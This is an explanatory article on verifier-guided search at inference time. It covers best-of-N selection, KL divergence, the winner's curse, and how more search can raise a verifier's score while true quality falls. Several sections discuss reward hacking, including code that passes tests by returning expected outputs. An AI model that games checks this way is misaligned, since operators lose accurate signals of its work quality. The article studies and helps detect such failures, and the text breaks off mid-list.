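# Verifier-guided search at inference time: how selecting outputs by a learned score changes what a model produces

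## What verifier-guided search is

Verifier-guided search is a method for improving the outputs of a generative model without retraining it. A program runs the model several times on the same input, a second model scores each result, and the program returns the one with the best score. Researchers use it on text, speech, music and images. It belongs to a wider family of methods called inference-time scaling, which *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (Wang, Wang and Nie, 2025) defines as using extra computation at deployment instead of costly retraining. That family also includes longer written reasoning and document retrieval, which may not involve choosing between outputs.

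The base model is the generator before any selection is applied. Its possible outputs and their probabilities make up the base distribution. The verifier scores those outputs, and it can be anything that returns a score, such as a speech recogniser, an image classifier or a program that runs tests on code. Much of the literature on text generation calls it a "reward model". The intended quality is what the user wants from the output. The verifier only estimates this quality, and errors in that estimate cause most of the method's problems.

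### Why the same input gives different outputs

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the program draws one at random according to those probabilities. The chosen token becomes part of the input for the next position, so a different word early on can change the rest of the answer. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0, the program always takes the most likely token, so repeated runs produce nearly the same text. Higher temperatures give less likely tokens a greater chance. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) used temperature 0 to generate a single answer to a problem and 0.7 to generate a hundred.

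Speech can work the same way. The speech model in *Llasa* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) draws 50 audio tokens for each second of sound, so a ten-second clip takes 500 draws in a row. Visitors to the *Llasa* demonstration page can compare three random readings of one sentence.

Diffusion models, which dominate image generation, get their randomness from a different source. They start from random noise and remove it in steps until a picture or a sound remains. Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* that the network's calculation is deterministic. The same noise gives the same picture, so choosing among outputs means choosing among noises, and some noises give better pictures than others.

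Often there is no single right output. *Inference-time Scaling for Diffusion-based Audio Super-resolution* (Jin, Ye and colleagues, 2025) addresses one example, restoring a recording's missing high frequencies. Many full recordings would sound identical without their high frequencies, so the input doesn't determine which one to restore. A model that always gives the same output for a given input tends to produce an average of the candidates, while a diffusion model produces one candidate per run, which may be good or bad.

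These varied outputs all come from one fixed set of weights, the numbers the network learned during training. The verifier scores the outputs without changing the weights.

### Best-of-N, once through

The simplest search is best-of-N: draw N independent outputs and deliver the one that the verifier scores highest. Suppose a speech synthesiser has to read out "The ferry to Larne leaves the north pier at ten past four", and N is 16. The synthesiser produces 16 recordings, each from a fresh random start. A speech recogniser transcribes all 16. The program compares each transcript with the sentence and computes the word error rate (WER), which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the target, here 12. Five of the 16 might come out like this (the readings are invented):

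| Reading | Transcript | Errors | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The ferry to Larne leaves the north | 5 missing | 42% |
| 2 | The ferry to Lorne leaves the north pier at ten past four | 1 wrong | 8% |
| 3 | The ferry to Larne leaves the north pier north pier at ten past four | 2 extra | 17% |
| 4 | The ferry to Larne leaves the north pier at 4:10 | 1 wrong, 2 missing | 25% |
| 5 | The ferry to Larne leaves the north pier at ten past four | none | 0% |

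The program delivers reading 5 and discards the rest. If c is the input and V is the verifier, the program draws x₁ to x₁₆ from the base distribution for c, computes V(xᵢ, c) for each, and keeps the xᵢ with the largest value. Here V is the negative of the WER.

Reading 4 may have been flawless, but it scored worse because the recogniser wrote the time in digits. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) had the same problem in *Reliable Neural-Codec Text-to-Speech by ASR Self-Verification and Distillation* and concluded that WER could not measure how well their models read numbers and dates. If readings 9 and 14 also match word for word, the score cannot distinguish between the three, even though one may sound bored and another warm.

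For this reason, some systems score more than the words. *Modeling, Scaling, and Decoding* (2026) scores speech containing nonverbal sounds using ratings from an audio-language model, a detector for the requested sound, a recogniser and a predictor of audio quality. *Beyond Prompt Adherence* (2026) selects in two stages. It first keeps the candidates that make the requested change to the voice while preserving the words and the speaker's identity, then favours those whose other measured properties changed least.

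Yu and Kang (2026), in *Best-of-N TTS Evaluation is Confounded by ASR Family Alignment*, call the plain recogniser version the standard inference-time remedy for word errors in current speech synthesis systems. It is good at removing catastrophic failures, which Asaria and colleagues defined as recordings that were silent, stopped almost at once or had a WER above 50%. On 26 hard prompts, their main model's failure rate fell from 27% with one draw to 15% with two, 4% with three and zero with four.

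That last figure comes from only 26 prompts. With so few, the usual rule of thumb for zero observed failures (3 divided by the number of trials) still allows a true failure rate of nearly 12%. Asaria and colleagues get 2% because they divide by 156 recordings instead. More importantly, the same recogniser check both picked the recordings and graded them. Asaria and colleagues call the numbers oracle-selection upper bounds. Oracle selection means that the evaluator itself, or the true answer, is used to pick the output.

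### A maths answer and a learned score

With the ferry sentence the verifier has the target text to compare against. A maths problem is harder to verify, because at the moment of use nobody supplies the answer. One of the problems in Cobbe and colleagues' paper concerns a kennel with 3 German Shepherds and 2 bulldogs. A shepherd eats 5 kg of food a day and a bulldog 3 kg; how much do they need in a week? The dogs eat 15 + 6 = 21 kg a day, so 147 kg. Their smaller model, allowed a single answer, computed 5 × 7 and 2 × 7 and arrived at 49. When the model of that size wrote many solutions and a verifier picked one, the pick was 147. (The examples in the paper are somewhat hand-picked, and on another, about a budget for school books, the verifier's pick was wrong too.)

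The verifier in this case is itself a language model, which takes a problem and one attempted solution and outputs a probability that the solution is correct. It might give the 147 solution 0.9 and the 49 solution 0.2, and the program would then return the first. Cobbe and colleagues used the generator to produce 100 solutions to each training problem, marked each one right or wrong by its final number alone, and trained the verifier to predict the mark. Some solutions reach the right number through faulty reasoning and are still marked right. If the user wants a sound argument as well as a correct number, the verifier has therefore learned to predict something slightly different from what the user wants, even before any search begins.

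That paper is the usual starting point for trained verifiers, but as Cobbe and colleagues note, a 2020 system for collaborative storytelling already ranked its samples with a model trained on human preferences. For some years, researchers used the idea mostly for text. It spread to other media in 2025, when Ma and colleagues applied it to images in January, Ye and colleagues to speech in February, and Jin and colleagues to audio restoration in August.

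### Scoring finished and unfinished outputs

An outcome verifier, often abbreviated ORM (for output or outcome reward model), scores a finished output, as the recogniser and the maths verifier above both do. A step verifier, or process reward model (PRM), scores a partial output, for instance after each line of a solution or, in Ye and colleagues' illustration, after every second of a ten-second clip. This lets a search abandon a bad beginning early. The common procedure is beam search, which keeps a handful of partial outputs, extends each in several ways, scores the extensions, keeps the best handful, and repeats until the outputs are complete.

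The abbreviations ORM and PRM cause confusion because the maths literature also uses them to describe training labels. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) defines an ORM as a model trained only on whether the final answer was right, and a PRM as one trained on labels for each step. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues had compared those two kinds of feedback in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). A verifier's training labels don't determine when its scores are used. Cobbe and colleagues' verifier learned only from final answers and made a prediction after every token, but it was used to rank complete solutions. It is an outcome verifier by timing, which is what matters to someone running a search.

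Scoring an unfinished solution also differs from scoring a finished one, because the verifier has to estimate whether the solution is likely to end up correct. A half-written solution can be free of mistakes and still not lead to a correct answer. *OVM* argues that typical reward models may miss this because they assess only the steps so far, not what is likely to follow.

### Selection and training

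Selecting outputs by a score leaves the base model's weights unchanged. An alternative is to update the weights by training the model against the score. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) divides such training methods into supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which it learns from feedback on its own outputs.

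Best-of-16 requires 16 generations and 16 scorings for every request, whereas training takes a lot of compute once and then requires only one generation per request. Selection is also easy to undo because it leaves the base model unchanged. An operator can switch off the verifier, or use one verifier for audiobooks and another for station announcements. Training changes the model itself, which affects everything it produces afterwards, including outputs for requests that no verifier ever scored.

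Selection can only return what the base model draws, however good the verifier is. Zhang and colleagues split the success of repeated sampling into coverage, the chance that at least one candidate is correct, and the quality of the step that picks it out. Asaria and colleagues tried ten prompts with rare words such as "otorhinolaryngologist", and only two of the prompts produced a faithful reading within three draws. Training can also reduce coverage. Cobbe and colleagues found that a generator trained for too long on the same problems became overconfident and its solutions too similar, which hurt performance far more with a hundred guesses than with one. They therefore stopped training after two passes through the data.

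The two approaches combine well enough that they can be hard to tell apart. Asaria and colleagues took the best verified recording for each training prompt and fine-tuned the speech model to imitate it, so that one draw would be as good as the best of several. On hard prompts, the single-draw failure rate fell from about 20% to about 10%. On ordinary prose it stayed at 5.8%, and the rate rose slightly for two other models, one of which hardly ever failed to begin with. Each of these figures comes from a single training run, so the small differences may be noise. The large drop on hard prompts looks real, but it is still well short of what four draws and a recogniser achieved by their own measure.

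### Drift, wanted and unwanted

When a verifier picks the highest-scoring of 16 candidates, the outputs users receive no longer follow the base model's distribution. Suppose a single run has a 10% chance of producing a reading that scores above some threshold. The chance that at least one of 16 runs does so is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%, and the user then gets a reading from the top tenth. Drift is this change from the base distribution to the distribution of delivered outputs. It is the purpose of the search, since without it users would get the base model's ordinary output for 16 times the compute.

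Selecting for a high score also selects for any other trait that tends to accompany one. If a speech recogniser scores the readings and makes fewer mistakes on slow, flat, over-articulated speech, the selected readings will be slower and flatter, even though the user didn't ask for that. When more search raises the score, only part of the change may be the quality the user wanted.

In a toy model, the score is V = Q + E, where Q is intended quality and E is the verifier's error, and the two are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 16 outputs then scores about 2.5 above the base average, with 1.25 from quality and 1.25 from error. Quality's share of the gain is var(Q) / (var(Q) + var(E)) for any number of outputs, so sampling more outputs keeps improving quality, and the score rises by a constant multiple of the quality gain.

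Real verifier errors can lead to verifier hacking (also called reward hacking or over-optimisation), in which more search raises the verifier's score while intended quality levels off or falls. Suppose one in several thousand sampled solutions is wrong but has a form that the maths verifier scores at 0.999. With 16 draws, such a solution rarely appears. With 10,000, one usually does, and the search selects it over correct solutions that score 0.9, so the average quality of what the user receives falls as the score rises. Taking the maximum of many imperfect scores is enough to cause this, even though the generator in best-of-N never receives the score.

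Ma and colleagues, who use the term for images, found a version of it in which each picture looked fine but the pictures grew more alike with more search. Their verifiers were image classifiers, and the search kept the pictures that a classifier assigned most confidently to the requested class. This improved a standard measure of recognisability, but a classifier scores one picture at a time, so the search did not account for variety. The loss of variety matters little to a user who wants one good picture of a dog, but it is a problem for a user who wants a thousand different dogs, and scoring each picture separately would not reveal it.

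Q is visible in the toy model, but in practice the user has only some other measurement of quality, whose errors may resemble the verifier's. Yu and Kang graded the same selected speech with recognisers from several families and found that the verifiers' ranking depended on the grader. Verifiers tended to look better when the grader came from their own family.

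## How far selection moves the outputs

In best-of-N, the number of candidates determines how far the selected outputs move from the base distribution, and the verifier determines the direction. At N = 16, a verifier that scored recordings by an arbitrary code computed from each file would move the outputs as far as an excellent verifier would, but not towards anything a user wants.

### The winner's rank

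We can rank all the outputs that the base model could produce for one input by the verifier's score. An output's quantile u is the chance that a new draw from the model scores no higher than it does, so the median output has u = 0.5 and the outputs near the top have u close to 1. We assume for now that no two outputs get the same score, so the quantile of a single draw is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

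The highest-scoring of N draws has a score quantile below t only if all N draws do, which happens with probability t^N. Differentiating gives the quantile's density, N·t^(N−1), and the mean quantile is N/(N+1). For N = 16, the mean is 0.94, and the chance that the selected draw comes from the bottom half of the base distribution is 0.5¹⁶, or one in 65,536.

A single draw has density 1 everywhere, so the density N·u^(N−1) is also the factor by which selection multiplies an output's probability. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) gives the distribution of selected outputs in this form. At N = 16, only the top 17% of base outputs become more likely. The factor is 16 at the top, 3.3 at the 90th percentile and about 1/2,000 at the median.

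Best-of-N can make an output, or a kind of output, at most N times as common as it is in the base model. If the base model garbles a name in one reading out of 10,000, best-of-16 returns a garbled name at most 16 times in 10,000, even if the verifier gives garbled names its highest scores. This limit protects only against rare faults. A trait found in 10% of base readings can still appear in most of the selected readings at N = 16 if every reading with the trait outscores every reading without it.

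The mean quantile, N/(N+1), is also the chance that the selected output scores higher than a single ordinary output from the base model, which is called the win rate. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains this with N + 1 draws from the base model, N for the search and one for comparison. Each draw is equally likely to score highest, so the highest is one of the search's draws N times out of N + 1. Best-of-16 therefore has a win rate of 94%, and best-of-256 has one of 99.6%. These wins are measured by the verifier's own scores, and selecting with the arbitrary code would give the same win rates when measured by that code's scores.

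### Measuring the shift in nats

The KL divergence summarises the whole shift in one number. For each delivered output, take the natural logarithm of the factor by which selection multiplied its probability, then average over the delivered outputs. The unit is the nat. For best-of-N the logarithm is ln N + (N−1)·ln u, and the winner's ln u averages −1/N, so the KL divergence is

ln N − (N−1)/N.

For N = 16 this is 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84 nats, and for N = 256 it is 5.55 − 1.00 = 4.55 nats.

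| N | Winner's mean quantile | Base outputs that become more likely | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | top 50% | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.800 | top 37% | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.941 | top 17% | 1.84 |
| 64 | 0.985 | top 6.4% | 3.17 |
| 256 | 0.996 | top 2.2% | 4.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | top 0.7% | 5.91 |

OpenAI's 2022 post *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives a way to picture these numbers. If a program keeps sampling until an output lands in a chosen set, the KL divergence from the base distribution is minus the logarithm of that set's probability. By this measure, best-of-16 moves the outputs as far as keeping only the top 16% of the base distribution, and best-of-256 moves them as far as keeping only the top 1.1%.

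Once N is large, each doubling adds about 0.7 nats of KL divergence from the base model, so best-of-N is a poor way to move outputs a long distance. In OpenAI's work on tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before true quality began to fall. Best-of-N would need around 60,000 samples to move that far.

Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and a verifier that scores 1 higher. With enough draws, the program nearly always returns 1, so the probability of that output nearly doubles. The KL divergence therefore levels off at ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value keeps growing with the number of draws.

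The formula is accurate when the N draws rarely include the same output twice. If no output has a base probability above δ, the formula overstates the KL divergence by at most 2N(N−1)δ. A ten-second clip made of 500 random tokens should usually meet that condition easily, but a short factual answer does not. When Beirami and colleagues asked a version of Google's Gemma model "What is the capital of France?", the formula already overstated the divergence noticeably at around N = 20.

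Tied scores have the same effect even when all the outputs differ. If a fifth of all base readings of the ferry sentence match it word for word, a search with a large N returns one of those readings at random, and the KL divergence levels off at ln 5, or 1.61 nats. Further draws then use more compute but barely change the output distribution.

Step-wise search selects repeatedly, and the shifts add up. Beirami and colleagues show that the total is at most the best-of-N figure multiplied by the number of steps. For example, a search that builds a ten-second audio clip one second at a time, with 16 candidates for each second, can move the outputs by up to 18.4 nats. The limit for best-of-16 over whole clips is 1.84 nats, although both searches generate 160 seconds of audio.

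KL divergence counts every change in probability, even those a reader or listener wouldn't notice. Gui and colleagues trained models in several ways and found large differences in answer length that the estimated KL did not reflect. An operator who cares about length, or about the pace of a spoken reading, has to measure it directly.

### The best trade between score and shift

Best-of-N buys a higher score at the price of distance from the base model. For any given distance, one distribution has the highest average score of all, the exponentially tilted distribution:

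p*(y) = p(y) · exp(λV(y)) / Z.

Here p(y) is the base probability of output y, V(y) is its score, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. λ sets how strongly the scores change the probabilities. At λ = 0, the base probabilities stay the same. At λ = 1, if one output scores two points higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of e², about 7.4.

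The tilted distribution p* makes the best trade between average score and KL divergence from the base. Let q be any distribution of delivered outputs, valued at its average score minus 1/λ times its KL divergence from the base. Substituting the definition of p* turns that value into (ln Z − KL(q, p*)) / λ. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the value is highest when q is p*. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves the matching result for a fixed KL limit, where the tilted distribution is the unique optimum. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has the same target distribution.

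Sampling from it directly is impractical for a language model. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) explains that the exact probability of the next token depends on a sum over every possible continuation, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with length. Best-of-N needs only samples and scores, so it matters how far the method falls short of the best possible trade-off.

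Best-of-N does nearly as well as the optimal tilt at the same KL divergence. If scores follow a normal distribution, a tilt of 1.84 nats raises the average score by 1.92 standard deviations, and best-of-16 raises it by 1.77. At 4.55 nats, the figures are 3.02 for the tilt and 2.83 for best-of-256. Gui and colleagues compared win rates, for which the optimal tilt uses the quantile u instead of the raw score. The gap is largest at N = 2, where best-of-2 wins 66.7% of the time and the optimal tilt wins about 67.6%. A simple threshold that delivers only the top 16% of outputs does worse, with a win rate of 92% at 1.84 nats, compared with 94% for best-of-16.

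Theorems also establish when the two distributions coincide, but they are less informative about searches of practical size. Yang and colleagues showed that best-of-N approaches the tilted distribution as outputs get longer, assuming that the model draws each token independently and that the score is a sum over tokens. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) extends this to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. Both results require N to grow exponentially with output length. For 500 tokens and a budget of 0.1 nats per token, N would be e⁵⁰, far more draws than anyone could make.

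Balasundaram and Rameshwar also found the exact condition for best-of-N and the tilt to be identical when the model makes a single draw from a continuous range. Best-of-N multiplies probabilities by N·u^(N−1) and the tilt multiplies them by exp(λV)/Z, so the factors agree everywhere only if ln u increases linearly with the score. In that case, the density of scores is highest at a maximum score and falls exponentially below it. There is no particular reason to expect such scores from a real verifier, so the near-matches for normal scores and for win rates are more useful in practice.

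Even the best tradeoff between average score and KL divergence has diminishing returns. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved that the gain in average score grows no faster than the square root of the KL divergence if extreme scores are at least about as rare as in a normal distribution. According to *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), two earlier experimental studies found square-root growth for both best-of-N and reinforcement learning. With normal scores, going from 16 draws to 256 takes 16 times the compute but multiplies the gain by only 1.6.

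### The winner's curse

These results all concern the verifier's score. How good the selected output is depends on how much of that score reflects quality. Khalaf and colleagues compare best-of-N to an auction in which each bidder estimates what an item is worth. The highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value and so pays too much, which economists call the winner's curse. Similarly, the highest-scoring output usually owes its score to both good quality and a verifier error in its favor.

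In the toy model from the previous section, where quality and error are both standard normal, best-of-16 raised the score by 2.50 (1.77 times its standard deviation of √2) but raised quality by only 1.25. An operator who treated the increase in score as the increase in quality would overstate the gain by a factor of two.

With 16 draws, the verifier's errors reduce the quality gain to 1.27, which a perfect verifier would reach with six. With 256 draws, the gain is 2.00, which a perfect verifier would reach with about 27.

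Selection gains less when the verifier is noisier. If the errors are twice as spread out as quality, best-of-16 gains 0.79 instead of 1.25, so search needs more draws to reach the same quality. But average quality still rises with every extra draw, because a higher score is always stronger evidence of quality when errors are normal and independent of quality.

### Errors that take over at the top

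Quality can fall as N grows only if errors dominate among the very highest scores. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) worked out when this happens for errors that are independent of quality. It depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows.

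In the toy model with normal errors, an output that scores about 10 most likely has a quality of about 5 and an error of about 5, because two values of 5 are far more probable together than a single value of 10. If instead the chance of an error above x is 1/x³, an error above 10 occurs once in a thousand outputs, while a quality above 5 occurs about once in 3.5 million. Nearly every output that scores about 10 therefore has ordinary quality and a huge error.

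Kwa and colleagues proved both cases for a rule that accepts only outputs scoring above a threshold, which is close to best-of-N with a large N. If the errors have light enough tails and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit as the threshold goes up. If the errors have heavy tails and quality has much lighter ones, average quality returns to the base average, so the search does no better or worse than a single draw.

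Both proofs need errors that are independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that real verifiers meet that condition. They give an example of a verifier whose errors average zero at every level of quality. For outputs within one standard deviation of average quality, the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 2. For all other outputs the score is exact. At very high scores, middling outputs with large errors outnumber the truly excellent ones, so quality stops improving. (The paper gives the limit as the base average. Working through its numbers gives one standard deviation above it, because the search still favours the best of the outputs with noisy scores. Quality hits a ceiling either way.)

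The same paper tested two openly available reward models for heavy tails. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, and the scores looked roughly normal. Its scores on 30,000 strings of random tokens were harder to interpret. A deliberate search for high-scoring strings also found little, since using the best one 1% of the time would raise the average score by less than 0.03 while shifting the output distribution by over 13 nats. These results are fair evidence that extreme scores are not common enough for an ordinary search to find. They can't rule out an extreme score that appears once in a million draws, and the shape of the score distribution doesn't show whether errors depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that they do, and that this is the likely reason for the falling quality that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured in *Scaling Laws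 for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

In training with a KL penalty, putting an upper limit on the score rules out heavy tails. This remedy from *Catastrophic Goodhart* does not carry over to best-of-N, which uses only the ranking of the candidates. Squeezing all scores into the range from 0 to 1 with a smooth increasing function preserves the ranking, so the same candidate wins.

### A worked example of rise and fall

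An invented example shows the whole pattern with a score that never exceeds 1. In it, 20% of the base model's outputs are good, and the verifier scores them 0.9. Another 0.1% are bad but have a feature that earns a score of 1. The remaining 79.9% are bad and score 0.2.

Best-of-N delivers a good output when at least one of the N draws is good and none is a bad output with the top score. The chance that no draw is a bad output with the top score is 0.999^N. That includes the cases in which every draw is a low-scoring bad output, which have probability 0.799^N, so the success rate is 0.999^N − 0.799^N.

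| N | Good outputs delivered | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.34 |
| 4 | 59% | 0.62 |
| 16 | 96% | 0.88 |
| 24 | 97% | 0.90 |
| 64 | 94% | 0.91 |
| 256 | 77% | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.96 |
| 10,000 | under 0.01% | 1.00 |

The first few draws help a lot, because searches with small N usually fail for lack of any good candidate. By N = 24, only 0.5% of searches lack one. A 25th draw would have a 0.092% chance of turning a failed search into a successful one and a 0.097% chance of doing the reverse, so the success rate peaks at 24. Khalaf and colleagues give conditions under which a quality curve has at most one such turning point. Beyond about 1,600 draws, the user would do better with a single unselected output.

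As N increases from 24 to 256, the average score rises from 0.90 to 0.92, but the share of good outputs drops by 20 percentage points. An operator who tracked only the score would see steady improvement and miss the drop in quality.

Best-of-N selection can raise an output's probability by at most a factor of N. The bad outputs with top scores make up 0.1% of the base distribution, so they can make up at most 1.6% of deliveries at N = 16, and the damage becomes severe only as N approaches 1,000. If they were ten times rarer, the peak in the success rate would move only from N = 24 to about N = 35, but the decline after it would be much slower. Best-of-1,000 would still deliver a good output 90% of the time, and the success rate would not fall to 37% until N = 10,000.

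This verifier would pass an ordinary accuracy test, because it scores a good output from the base model above a bad one 99.9% of the time. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) studied verifiers that mostly rank pairs of typical base outputs correctly. They proved that best-of-N with such a verifier achieves an optimal win rate, judged by true quality, when N is well chosen, but that too large an N can still lead to verifier hacking. The verifier gets one output in a thousand badly wrong. A test on typical pairs seldom includes such an output, but a search through 1,000 candidates finds at least one 63% of the time and returns it.

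## Choosing the verifier and the search method

A search needs a verifier to score the candidates and a method for finding high-scoring ones. The choice of verifier matters more, because a stronger search method only finds outputs that the verifier scores more highly.

### Verifiers for speech

A speech recogniser checks whether the words are right. Its score doesn't measure tone or voice, and it can miss slurred words because recognisers use the surrounding words to resolve unclear sounds. For example, "norf pier" may be transcribed as "north pier" and counted as correct.

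Speaker-verification models estimate whether two recordings come from the same person. The model turns each recording into a list of a few hundred numbers, and the score is how similar the new recording's list is to a reference recording's. Training teaches the model to ignore the words, so a reading that skips half the sentence in the right voice can score as well as a complete one. The numbers may also reflect the microphone and the room, in which case a search will favour readings that reproduce the reference recording's hiss.

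An emotion model gives a probability for each of a few labels, such as angry, sad or neutral, or places the voice on a scale from calm to excited. Much of the usual training data is acted speech, which is more exaggerated than most people want from an audiobook. The score also doesn't measure whether the emotion suits the sentence.

A listener-rating predictor estimates the average mark, usually from 1 to 5, that a panel would give a recording. It's good at detecting noise, clicks and metallic voices. Most of these predictors receive only the audio, so a clean recording of the wrong sentence can get a high mark. Panels also tend to rate short clips, which give little indication of whether a long passage is monotonous.

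All four kinds of verifier usually take little compute compared with generation. A speech model like *Llasa* runs its network 500 times for a ten-second clip. A speaker, emotion or rating model typically needs one run for the whole clip. A recogniser that writes its transcript token by token needs one run for the audio and perhaps 20 more for the ferry sentence. Adding a second verifier therefore takes far less compute than doubling N, unless that verifier is much larger than the generator.

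### Verifiers for text

Most trained reward models learn from pairs of answers in which a person has marked the one they preferred. The score estimates that preference, including any taste for long or confident answers. The model scores answers without looking anything up, so a plausible but false date may lower the score very little. A reward model the same size as the generator does about as much arithmetic per token, but it finishes much sooner because it processes the whole answer in parallel.

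Step verifiers are harder to train because they need a label for every step. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, first trained one on a public set of human labels for solutions written by GPT-4. Their own generator was a version of Google's PaLM 2, and even plain best-of-N could exploit the verifier on that model's solutions. They suspected that the two models' solutions differed too much. They then replaced the human labels with estimates of how often their own generator reached the right answer when it repeatedly finished the solution from each step. An operator who downloads a step verifier trained on another model's outputs may run into the same problem.

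*When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey, reports that step verifiers are better at assessing the logic of mathematical language than the nuances of ordinary prose. The compute they need depends on whether the software stores their earlier calculations. If it does, scoring every step of a ten-step solution takes about as much compute as processing the solution once. Otherwise, the verifier starts again from the top for each step and processes 55 steps' worth of text instead of ten.

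Ranking finished solutions with a step verifier requires combining each solution's step scores into one. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, tried six ways with best-of-8. The last step's score, the average, the minimum and the product all gave accuracies between 72.0% and 72.7%, too close to tell apart. The sum gave 67.6% and the maximum gave 68.8%. A sum favours solutions with many steps, and a maximum can be high despite a bad step if any other step scores well.

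A language model can also act as a judge, with a prompt that describes what to grade. This requires no training and can cover qualities that no existing reward model measures. But a judge from the generator's own family may miss the generator's mistakes, and a scale of 1 to 10 leaves many ties among 256 candidates. A judge can also use the most compute of these options, because if it writes out its reasoning, it may produce more text than the candidate it is grading.

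A program can check an output by running tests on code, checking a formal proof or comparing a number with a known answer. These checks are exact within their scope but detect nothing outside it, so a function that just returns the expected outputs for the tested inputs passes. They usually need negligible compute, though generated code has to run on an isolated machine. Execution results can also train a learned verifier. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* describes BoostAPR, a program-repair system with two reward models trained this way, and takes it as evidence that several checkable signals are more reliable than a single learned critic.

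The score that takes the least compute is the generator's own confidence in its output, usually measured as perplexity. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) compares it with a step verifier on 5,975 reasoning questions, using the same beam search for both scores and widening it from one candidate per step to 16.

| Generator | Accuracy with no selection | With the step verifier, 16 candidates | Change with perplexity, 16 candidates |
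|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.7% | 75.1% | about 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.2% | 65.4% | −5.4 points |
| Mistral 7B | 42.3% | 51.2% | −3.9 points |

The step verifier helped all three models, while perplexity helped none. It is less clear whether perplexity did harm, since the drop for Llama is only about 1.5 times its standard error.

Dalal and colleagues explain the contrast with a formula for the largest useful number of candidates, 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²). Δ is the gap in quality between one correct candidate and the wrong ones, and σ is the spread of the verifier's errors. A gap of 2σ allows 8 candidates and a gap of 3σ allows 91, so a modest improvement in the verifier supports a much larger search.

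The formula is less convincing as a stopping rule. It marks roughly the point where the best-scoring wrong candidate starts to outscore the correct one on average. But under the same assumptions, the correct candidate is still more likely to win than any particular wrong one, so selection beats a random pick at every N. Selecting by perplexity would make answers worse only if its errors depended on quality, for instance if fluent steps that skip the difficult part got high scores.

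### Testing a verifier on its winners

A verifier's published accuracy is usually measured on ordinary outputs, but a search returns the outputs the verifier scores highest. At N = 256, the average winner ranks in the top 0.4% of the base distribution by score, and a random sample of 200 outputs contains about one from that range.

In the earlier worked example of rise and fall, someone who labels 200 random outputs has an 18% chance of finding at least one of the bad outputs with top scores, but can expect to find about 45 by labeling the winners of 200 searches at N = 256 instead.

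The winners can therefore serve as the test set:

1. Take a few hundred inputs like those the system will serve, and draw the planned N candidates for each.
2. Score every candidate. From each pool, set aside the top-scored candidate and one chosen at random.
3. Label both groups without knowing which candidate came from which. The labels should come from people, an exact check or an evaluator that shares no lineage with the verifier.
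4. Compare how often the verifier is right in each group.

If a score above 0.5 means "good", the verifier in the worked example correctly classifies 99.9% of random outputs but only 77% of the outputs selected at N = 256.

Even after a drop like this, the search is still useful, because the winners are far better than random outputs. To find out whether a smaller search would do better, the operator can reuse the same pools and label the winner among the first 16 candidates, then among the first 64. If the share of good winners falls as N grows, N is too large. With 200 inputs, each share has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so small changes are weak evidence.

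For graded quality, such as a listener's rating, the winners' average rating at each N is more informative than how closely their scores match their ratings. Scores and ratings will correlate less among winners even if the verifier is sound, because the winners' scores cover a narrower range. The winner's curse also makes these scores overstate quality, even while the search is still working well.

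A related experiment shows the problem in real verifiers. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, sampled up to 256 first steps for each maths problem and checked whether the verifier kept at least one that could still lead to the right answer. As the number of samples grew, more problems had such a step, but the rate at which the verifier kept one rose only slightly, levelled off or fell.

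### The search algorithms

Weighted best-of-N is a useful variant of best-of-N for problems with short final answers. It adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same answer and returns the answer with the largest total. If three solutions to the kennel problem end in 147 and score 0.5 each, their total of 1.5 beats a single solution that ends in 49 and scores 0.9. This gives a single anomalous score less influence, but it only works when the program can tell that two answers are the same, so it can't be used to choose between readings of a sentence.

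With 16 candidates and four continuations each, Snell and colleagues' version of beam search works like this:

1. Draw 16 first steps.
2. Score them and keep the best four.
3. Draw four possible next steps for each, which makes 16 candidates again.
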